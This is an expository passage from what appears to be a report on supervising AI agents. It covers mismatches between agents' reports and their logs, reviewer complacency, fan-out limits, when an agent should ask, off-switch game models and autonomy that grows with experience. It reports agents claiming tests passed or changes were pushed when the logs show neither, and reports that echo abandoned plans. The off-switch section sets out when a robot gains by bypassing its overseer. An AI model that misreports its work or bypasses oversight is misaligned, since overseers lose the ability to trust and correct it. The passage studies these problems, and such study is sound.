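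The figure of one in eleven sounds worse than it is, because the counting method limited how much a report could cover. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims, each of which could count towards only one action. Such a report could cover at most 7% of the log. "I updated all twelve test files" would count as covering only one action. Few readers want a list of every file the agent opened, so it would be more useful to know how often reports leave out the actions that matter most. In these sessions, 1,148 actions matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. A future study could count how many of them the reports mentioned.

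Some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. In one, the agent claimed that all tests passed, although it had only searched the text of the test files and never run a test. In another, the agent claimed that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They drew this sample from claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, so the result isn't an error rate for reports in general. They also had a language model judge such claims across all the sessions, but they drew no conclusions from its verdicts because it accepted agents' claims too readily.

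Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps in their plans. The problem was with the reports, not the changes of plan themselves. Agents often learn something as they work, and developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when an agent had strayed further from its plan.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, and its report mentions an edit and a test run. Both of those actions appear in the plan, in the same order, but only the edit appears in the log. The study's index subtracts one match from the other:

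*C*(report, plan) − *C*(report, log) = 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5,

where *C* is the share of the report's actions that also appear, in the same order, in the plan or the log. A positive result means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three sources, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally tend to repeat the plan. When agents had followed their plans exactly, the reports were usually closer to the log. The index rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), and after the largest departures the reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log.

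Part of that correlation may come from how the measures work, because a log with no test runs or other commands will match both the plan and the report badly, which raises the measured departure and the index together. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result but doesn't fully remove this problem. Comparing each report with a plan from a similar but unrelated session would show how much of the drift is real. The study also sorted actions into only six broad types, so it counted running a test and running any other command as the same type.

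A developer shouldn't treat agreement between an agent's plan and its report as confirmation that the agent did what it planned, because the same model wrote both and the report may be repeating the plan. Only the log or the finished work can show whether the agent ran the tests.

### Why checking can feel thorough and still fail

People often don't notice that they have stopped checking properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some skipped checks deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked properly, for example when one found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

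The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a plausible defect but passed the supplied checks. In the last two, it failed the checks, with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

They readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

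In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did something beyond the compulsory check, but it often couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks, people produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't recognise what it meant.

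Visible failures may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence that the effect fades, because the second figure comes from only six people and overall detection was about the same before and after people had seen a visible failure. The difference between visible and silent defects is much clearer, and it supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. The share of silent defects people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so it is hard to generalize about how many they catch.

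### What to put in front of the person

An assistant should start its report with the details a person couldn't work out from a plausible summary. For a flight booking, these are the date, airport and price, followed by anything the assistant assumed or failed to find. It might have assumed that the traveller had only hand luggage, and left out one airline because its website didn't load. The assistant should also point out any change from the plan, such as a stop on what was meant to be a direct flight, and any deadline, such as free cancellation ending at midnight.

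Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim of success to the action that verified it, and marking any claim for which the log contains no such action. "All tests pass" would then link to the test run and its output, or carry a warning that no test ran. Software can do this from an automatic log, without relying on the agent's account. Dissanayake and colleagues add that a system could explain what a passed check establishes and highlight the requirements that nobody has tested. In the billing task, a note that no test had included a refund would have pointed directly to the defect.

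No experiment has yet shown that such a display helps people catch more errors. In the closest test, the specification interface listed assumptions, but people still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. Its check marks came from the agent's reasoning, so marks based on independent checks might help people catch more. Warnings alone may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 56% of developers accepted malicious code from an agent even when a monitor explicitly warned them.

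### How many agents can one person supervise?

Keeping track of what agents did takes longer when a person runs several at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly do so, and eight of them usually ran three coding sessions. They sometimes returned to a session to find that the agent had been waiting for an answer.

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of the limit, called fan-out. In the version from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, it is

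fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1,

where *N* is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and *I* is how long a person needs to attend to it. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the person can attend to four others while it works. The answer is 20/5 + 1, or five agents.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes this as an upper bound for identical robots with independent tasks. Five agents would fill every minute of a 25-minute cycle, and if two stopped at the same time, one would have to wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy per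 cent of 25 minutes is 17.5 minutes, enough for three agents.

Switching between agents takes time too. The person has to choose which agent to deal with and remember what it was doing, and both get harder as the number of agents grows. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining context is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. They also point out that slowing a robot down lets a person leave it alone for longer, so a higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done.

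Cummings and Mitchell correct the formula by adding the average time *W* that a vehicle waits for attention:

fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1.

If each agent waits five minutes, the estimate falls from five agents to 20/(5 + 5) + 1, or three. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones at one of four levels of automation. Counting the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level. Most of the waiting time, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, occurred because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention.

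One display seems to have made this worse. It highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the comparison is tentative.

The formula doesn't account for software agents that make a silent mistake, which may still report success. The time a person spends attending to an agent must therefore include checking its work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the silent defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. If agents run alone for 20 minutes, a person could supervise four at the first pace but only two at the second. Someone who comfortably supervises four agents may therefore be able to do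 so because they are missing mistakes.

Better displays can reduce the waiting. Long and colleagues built a tool that shows which tasks depend on each other, saves a summary of each session and flags agents that need an answer. Sixteen people used it for one set of short coding tasks and worked without it on another. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

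The experiment also didn't require anyone to review the code or merge the changes. It therefore shows that a good overview lets people keep more agents busy, but not that they can catch an extra agent's mistakes. Long and colleagues recommend pairing the overview with a quick way to reach the code and other evidence developers need to judge the work.

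## How can an assistant decide whether to act or to ask?

Someone supervising three or four agents can't answer a question about every step. Too many questions take up the time the person needs to check the agents' work, but an agent that asks too rarely has to guess. Decision theory gives a rule for when a question is worth the interruption, and researchers have recently begun training language models to decide when to ask.

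### Three choices and two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that added a scheduling assistant to the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they wanted to check their calendar or arrange a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

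It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the person wants the action, an option's expected utility is *p* times its value if they want the action, plus (1 − *p*) times its value if they don't.

Suppose the assistant handling the cancelled flight has found a seat on the 6:10 and isn't sure the traveller would want it. The values in this table are only an illustration.

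| Option | Value if the traveller wants the 6:10 | Value if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 7 | −2 | 7*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 2 |
| Book | 10 | −40 | 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40 |

If the traveller wants the flight, booking it is better than asking, because asking interrupts them and someone else may take the seat. If they don't want it, booking wastes a non-refundable fare, while asking only interrupts them.

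Asking is better than doing nothing when 9*p* − 2 > 0, which means *p* is above 2/9, or about 0.22. Booking is better than asking when 50*p* − 40 > 9*p* − 2, which means *p* is above 38/41, or about 0.93. Between these two thresholds, the assistant should ask. Even an assistant that is 90% sure should ask, because asking is worth 6.1 on average and booking only 5.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If the fare were partly refundable and a wrong booking cost only 5, the assistant should book whenever *p* was above 0.5. Horvitz gives the example of a user absorbed in another task. An unwanted action then does more harm, so the system should be more certain before it acts. LookOut let users set the values of the outcomes or choose the two thresholds directly.

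LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. It waited longer before offering help with a long message, because users wanted time to read it first. If a user ignored its question, it withdrew. A travel assistant that is unsure could hold a seat for free instead of buying it.

The rule works only if *p* is accurate. Suppose the assistant estimates *p* at 0.95, but travellers want the flight in only 70% of such cases. The assistant will book and lose an average of 5, whereas asking would have gained an average of 4.3.

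### What if the person approves a bad action?

The calculation so far assumes that the traveller always refuses a flight they don't want. Suppose instead that they catch the mistake with probability *r*. If they miss it, the assistant books the flight, which costs 40 on top of the 2 for the interruption. Asking about an unwanted flight is then worth −2 − 40(1 − *r*) on average, so the expected utility of asking is

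7*p* + (1 − *p*)(−2 − 40(1 − *r*)).

Asking compares best with the alternatives at *p* = 0.8, where doing nothing and booking are both worth 0. At lower *p*, asking does worse relative to doing nothing, and at higher *p*, it does worse relative to booking. At *p* = 0.8, asking is worth 8*r* − 2.8, which is positive only if *r* is above 0.35. So if the traveller catches fewer than 35% of unwanted bookings, the assistant should never ask.

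| Share of unwanted bookings the traveller catches | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 and 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.59 and 0.91 |
| 60% | 0.72 and 0.88 |
| 35% or less | Never |

With these payoffs and a catch rate as low as the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, the assistant should book the flight when *p* is above 0.8 and otherwise do nothing. A rule that assumes perfect answers can therefore lead the assistant to ask far too many questions. This doesn't show that coding agents should never ask, because coding commands and flights have different payoffs.

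The required catch rate has a simple general form. Let *b* be the value of a wanted action and *a* the value of asking about it first. Let *c* be the cost of asking about an unwanted action, and *h* the harm from carrying it out. Asking is best for some *p* only if

*r* > (1 − *a*/*b*) + *c*/*h*.

In the example, the required catch rate is 0.30 + 0.05, or 0.35. Raising the harm from 40 to 4,000 lowers it only to about 0.30, because when a mistake would be disastrous and the person is unlikely to catch it, doing nothing is safer than asking. Reducing the losses from asking has a larger effect. If asking kept 9.5 of the 10 points and a needless question lost 0.5, a catch rate just above 0.06 would be enough.

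However, if an assistant asks more questions because each one takes little effort to answer, approval fatigue may lower *r*. Designers should therefore estimate *r* for the number of questions people will see in normal use, not for a single question in a test without distractions.

### Questions the person can answer

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a system should hand over a decision when its own expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the loss from asking. An assistant therefore shouldn't ask just because it is very uncertain. It may have no idea whether a forty-minute connection will be long enough on Friday, but asking the traveller is unlikely to help because they probably don't know either. Asking whether they would accept a train is more useful because they know the answer.

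Sometimes the assistant can find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or ask a busy person. The agent's best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. In one numerical example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60.

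The agent must also choose which question to ask. In the method from *Value of Information* (2026), a language model proposes several questions and plausible answers to each. The method estimates how much those answers would improve the final decision, then subtracts a penalty for asking. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it and repeats the process. For the stranded traveller, a question about window seats might not change the choice, so it would be more useful to ask about checked luggage, which might rule out half the flights.

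### Why would a machine let a person overrule it?

A designer can use Horvitz's rule to decide when a question is useful. A related problem is whether a machine with a goal has any reason to let a person stop it, since being stopped usually keeps it from reaching that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot is considering an action that has some value *U* to a person. The robot's objective is a high *U*, but *U* is unknown to it. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide.

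A rational person who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that *U* is 10 and a 10% chance that it is −40. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the person blocks the action in the bad case. The extra 4 points come from the person's knowledge. If the robot were certain that *U* was 10, deferring would gain nothing.

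Uncertainty about what the person wants therefore gives the robot a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad.

The reason weakens when the person makes mistakes. If they catch bad actions with probability *r* and wrongly refuse good ones with probability *q*, deferring in this example is worth

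0.9 × 10(1 − *q*) − 0.1 × 40(1 − *r*) = 5 + 4*r* − 9*q*.

Deferring is better than acting only if 4*r* > 9*q*, where *r* is the chance that the person stops a bad action and *q* is the chance that they refuse a good one. Even if the person stops every bad action, the robot does better to bypass them if they refuse more than 44% of good ones. If the robot is certain its action is good, any chance of a mistaken refusal makes deferring worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the machine learns the person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person isn't fully rational, the machine has a reason to leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

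For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and *π*′(*U*) is how steeply that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person distinguishes well between good and bad actions. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

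The model probably underestimates human error. It gives the probability of approval as 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 5, someone would refuse an action worth 10 about 12% of the time but approve one worth −40 only about 0.03% of the time. Under this formula, people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The testers in Anthropic's trial, who mostly approved dangerous commands, don't fit this pattern.

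In the model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot resists correction, but designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too unsure achieves little. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance.

### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that always deferring can be a mistake even if the person is perfectly rational.

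In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is "legacy" code for 1.0 or "modern" code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without describing the code, the user should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Legacy code can do little damage, and the user can infer that any code the assistant asks about is modern.

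But the assistant does best to say which kind of code it has. The user can then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. This is a theoretical argument for permission prompts that show what an action will do. Partial improvements are less predictable, since the assistant's best policy can be to defer less after the person gains some information.

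*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the model to a series of decisions in which asking carries a penalty. At each step, the agent acts or asks while the person chooses whether to trust it or check. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near danger, the simulated person learned to check there, and the agent stopped entering the lava. Overman and Bayati also report fewer safety violations in a test where one language model used realistic software tools and another oversaw it. Their main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains from acting more independently can't make the person worse off. But designers would have to build those conditions into the system, and the person can't intervene unless the agent asks.

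These results are about incentives. Today's assistants don't usually choose the action they calculate to be most valuable to the user, so the theorems can't predict whether a particular language model will defer, which depends largely on its training.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Standard training often rewards a model for how good its next reply looks. A finished answer tends to look more helpful than a question, so the model learns to guess rather than ask. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded replies for what happened later in the conversation. After each candidate reply, another model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward combined success at the task with a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

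They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, this way. In coding tasks with simulated users, its pass rate rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, while instructing the original model to ask questions raised it to 11.0%. When 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, those using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those using the original.

When Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on ambiguous and clear questions of a kind it hadn't trained on, it also asked more needless questions.

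| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to collaborate | 52.8% | 27.7% |

If one request in ten were ambiguous, the trained model would ask about 5.3 useful and 24.9 needless questions per 100 requests, while the original model would ask about 1.6 useful and 8.6 needless ones. Training would make the model ask about three times as many questions, with only a slightly larger share of them useful. Some people in the writing study also complained about having to repeat information they had already given.

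### Charging for the user's effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalized an agent for asking bad questions. They gave the agent coding and research requests with details removed, and gave simulated users the full versions. The agent earned a reward for completing the task and for following the user's preferences about communication. It also gained 0.05 if the user could answer all its questions from the full request. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work from the user, such as reading the code.

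Before training, the agent asked a question in half of the sessions with a vague coding request. After training, it asked one in all of them, but still rarely asked when the request was precise. A version trained without the rewards for good questions asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible to answer.

The results were less impressive with real people. Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience use three agents, with 100 sessions for each agent. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79%. But it solved 71% of the problems, while the same model solved 70% before training and GPT-5 solved 85%. Participants complained that questions were excessive or generic, and that an agent went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. Unlike ordinary users, they could see the full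 problem and a correct solution, so the study probably understates how hard the questions would be to answer.

Rewards like these implicitly set thresholds like Horvitz's. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that uncovered missing information and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. A question therefore raises the reward on average if it has more than a 25% chance of uncovering missing information, even before counting a further reward for finding more of it. The model can gain even when almost three in four of its questions are useless. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that help people with tasks, sets the threshold explicitly. Its robot asks when the estimated probability that it should ask exceeds the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty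 for a mistake is twenty times as large, the threshold is 5%.

### Confident guesses

Trinh and colleagues built their benchmark to measure whether agents notice that they need help. In each of its 300 tasks, three to five essential pieces of information are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agents could get the missing information by asking a simulated person the right question, but they could notice most gaps only after starting work. The table shows the results for database queries. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

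| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model solved more than 9.4% of software engineering tasks when it had to ask. Solved tasks fell partly because the benchmark requires an agent to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time. The share of gaps the agents asked about is a fairer measure, but it was still low.

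The two GPT models usually failed because they didn't detect that anything was missing and went ahead on false assumptions. Claude more often detected a problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Better uncertainty estimates would help a model detect that something is missing, but wouldn't necessarily make it act on a problem it has already detected.

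Training helped a model find more gaps and ask more relevant questions. A model that Trinh and colleagues trained only on database tasks also got better at asking in software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks got better at asking in database tasks. This suggests that the training taught something general about noticing gaps, though each test used only 30 new tasks.

Training can also make a model stop asking questions too soon. In one training run reported in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its average reward was still 0.881, compared with 0.918 for another training method, so the average barely reflected the failure.

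### Fewer questions or better ones?

More recent models seem to differ greatly in how well they ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks in which simulated users revealed their preferences only if asked. Each question carried a penalty, which was larger if the question was hard to read or if the agent could have found the answer itself. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and xAI's Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions, per unit of penalty, as any of the other six. On phone-support tasks, GPT-6-Astra asked an average of 1.6 questions and scored 31.9 points higher than when it couldn't ask. GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained only 5.5 points.

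Zhang and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the number of questions. Telling the models to ask sparingly lowered the cost by only 16%. A rule that compared the expected information from a question with its cost, adapted from *Value of Information*, didn't lower the total cost. The rule depends on the model's own estimates and on a threshold that Zhang and colleagues hadn't fully optimised, so this result doesn't refute Horvitz's approach. It does show that a sound formula can fail when a language model supplies the estimates.

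A fixed limit on the number of questions worked more reliably.

| Limit per task | Reduction in cost to the user | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 80% |

The best limit on questions depended on the model. Given the value that Zhang and colleagues placed on users' attention, the three most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one. A fixed limit would be a poor safeguard for dangerous actions, because an agent that had used up its questions would have to carry on without asking. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by exempting the confirmations required by the customer-service rules from the limit.

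In one version, the model checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers before asking it, which lowered the cost by another 13% with little loss of performance. But the check could cause overconfidence. In shopping tasks, it sometimes mistook the options listed on a product page for the user's preferences and blocked questions the agent should have asked. Even with unlimited questions, agents in these tasks learned only 31% of what the shoppers wanted.

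A small model can also learn to choose better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters by rewarding it for asking relevant questions that users could answer. The paper reports that this model matched GPT-5 on incomplete coding requests while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, and their behaviour can change the result. When simulated users revealed only what the agent asked about, checking questions against the record raised GPT-6-Astra's score by 11.7 points under a one-question limit. When they followed the benchmark's original instructions, the same check lowered the score by 2.5 points.

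Simulated users also tend to answer attentively, as if *r* were close to 1, so an agent that trains with them has little chance to learn that a tired person may say yes to anything. Researchers could add simulated users who approve some bad proposals without reading them, at rates measured in real people. Agents might then learn to ask fewer yes-or-no questions and more that can't be answered with just a yes, such as whether the traveller would rather arrive late tonight or leave at six tomorrow.

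## Should autonomy grow with experience and track record?

A traveller who has let an assistant book twenty trips will probably want it to ask fewer questions than it did on the first. By then the traveller may have learned where the assistant tends to go wrong, or the assistant may have shown that it rarely books the wrong flight. These are separate reasons to loosen supervision, because a skilled user may still have an unreliable assistant, and the user of a reliable one may have stopped checking its work.

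### Who changes the level?

An adaptive system changes its own autonomy level. For example, an assistant might stop asking about train tickets after the traveller has approved ten. In an adaptable system, only the person can change the level. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, lists who decides when to switch on automation as one of the important design choices.

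The case for adaptive levels is that people often need help most when they are too busy to ask for it. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), operators supervised simulated air and ground vehicles. Software took over recognising targets only when an operator began to miss changes on the display. Operators noticed more changes and reported less workload this way than when the software ran all the time.

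The argument for adaptable levels is that people are more likely to know the level if they set it themselves. With an adaptive assistant, the traveller has to keep track of the current level as well as the assistant's actions. Someone who expects to be asked before every payment may take silence to mean that the assistant hasn't paid for anything. With adaptable levels, though, people may choose a setting in a moment of irritation and leave it in place for months.

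In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) separated the effect of the level of automation from the effect of switching it on and off. Participants ran a simulated control task while also doing a monitoring task. They had a low, intermediate or high level of automation for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time and worked by hand for the rest.

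Awareness depended mainly on the level of automation, and how heavy the workload felt depended mainly on the share of time automation was running. Awareness was highest at intermediate levels, and better when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or with carrying out the decisions. Performance, however, was highest at a low level of automation. When automation ran for more of the time, participants felt their workload was lighter and did better on the second task.

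Letting an assistant work alone for longer may therefore relieve its user without keeping them better informed. But the periods of automation followed a schedule, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system or a person would choose better moments to switch.

### An agent that learns from approvals

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that adjusts its autonomy to each developer's past decisions. A small statistical model, separate from the language model that writes the code, scores every proposed action using 13 features, such as the size of the change and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. For example, if the developer has approved five actions on one file and refused three on another, the agent becomes less likely to ask about the first file and more likely to ask about the second.

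In the demonstration, Hedwig silently carried out actions that scored above 0.90. It also carried out those that scored between 0.20 and 0.90, but listed them for the developer to inspect afterwards. It stopped to ask only when the score was below 0.20. If the score is a fair estimate of the chance that the developer would approve, Hedwig will make some changes that the developer would probably refuse. That is reasonable for an edit that takes seconds to undo, but Hedwig doesn't yet take into account whether a change can be undone.

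Developers using Hedwig can also set absolute limits, look up the current thresholds, and withdraw trust from one part of a project without erasing the rest of the history.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. Each run involved 11 changes to a small program. With the cautious history, Hedwig asked about six changes, including all four that another language model judged to need approval. Claude Code, which had written instructions instead of a history, asked about only two of those four. With the permissive history, Hedwig still asked about four changes, although the same model judged that none needed approval. Each result comes from a single run, and no real developers took part.

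A developer with approval fatigue could teach the agent to ask less often. The developer would then have fewer chances to refuse, so the mistake may last. Hedwig reduces this risk by also recording how carefully the developer reviews changes and whether the code fails its tests. A failed test is better evidence than the lack of a refusal because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

In a separate demonstration, Hedwig also learned, for all three invented developers, to give more weight to the language model's confidence in its own proposals. This could be risky, since the agents in *HiL-Bench* often acted on false assumptions without detecting that anything was missing.

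### What experienced users do

The best evidence on how supervision changes with experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

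Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Alternatively, experienced users may simply trust the agent more and do little extra checking.

A simple calculation suggests that the change from approving to interrupting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose the interruption rate depended only on whether a session had manual approval. A rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would then raise interruptions from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% without it:

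0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

A gap that large is possible, but other differences between new and experienced users probably contributed. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and their turns may be longer. If every user were equally likely to interrupt in any given minute, doubling the length of a turn would raise the chance of an interruption from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), even if nobody watched more closely.

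People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These figures cover all users, so they don't show which reasons account for the rise.

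Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), while only 11% of pauses were to get approval or confirmation before an action. These pauses involve even users who approve every action automatically, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

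The data can't show whether experience changed anyone's behaviour, because users chose their own settings and whether to keep using the product. Someone whose agent deleted a week's work might have left after ten sessions. The people who reached 750 sessions could then be more trusting on average even if nobody had changed their habits. It would help to follow the same people over time, and even more to randomly assign them different starting settings.

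Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from users discovering that they could turn it off. Since August 2026, new users on most plans have started with automated action review instead, which gives them greater autonomy before they gain experience.

The figures show that experienced users still intervene, which counts against the idea that they stop supervising altogether. But the figures are weak evidence that these users check more.

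A user's knowledge of the subject may be a better reason to loosen supervision than time spent with the tool. In a later analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with more expertise in the subject of a session got more work from the agent per instruction and succeeded more often, though the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. Experts may be better at giving instructions and at recognising a bad result. But some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted agents more when working in areas they didn't know themselves.

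### Prescriptions in stages

An organisation can also loosen supervision on a schedule. In October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians' review has three stages. The table combines details from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

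| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | The next 500 or so | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week |

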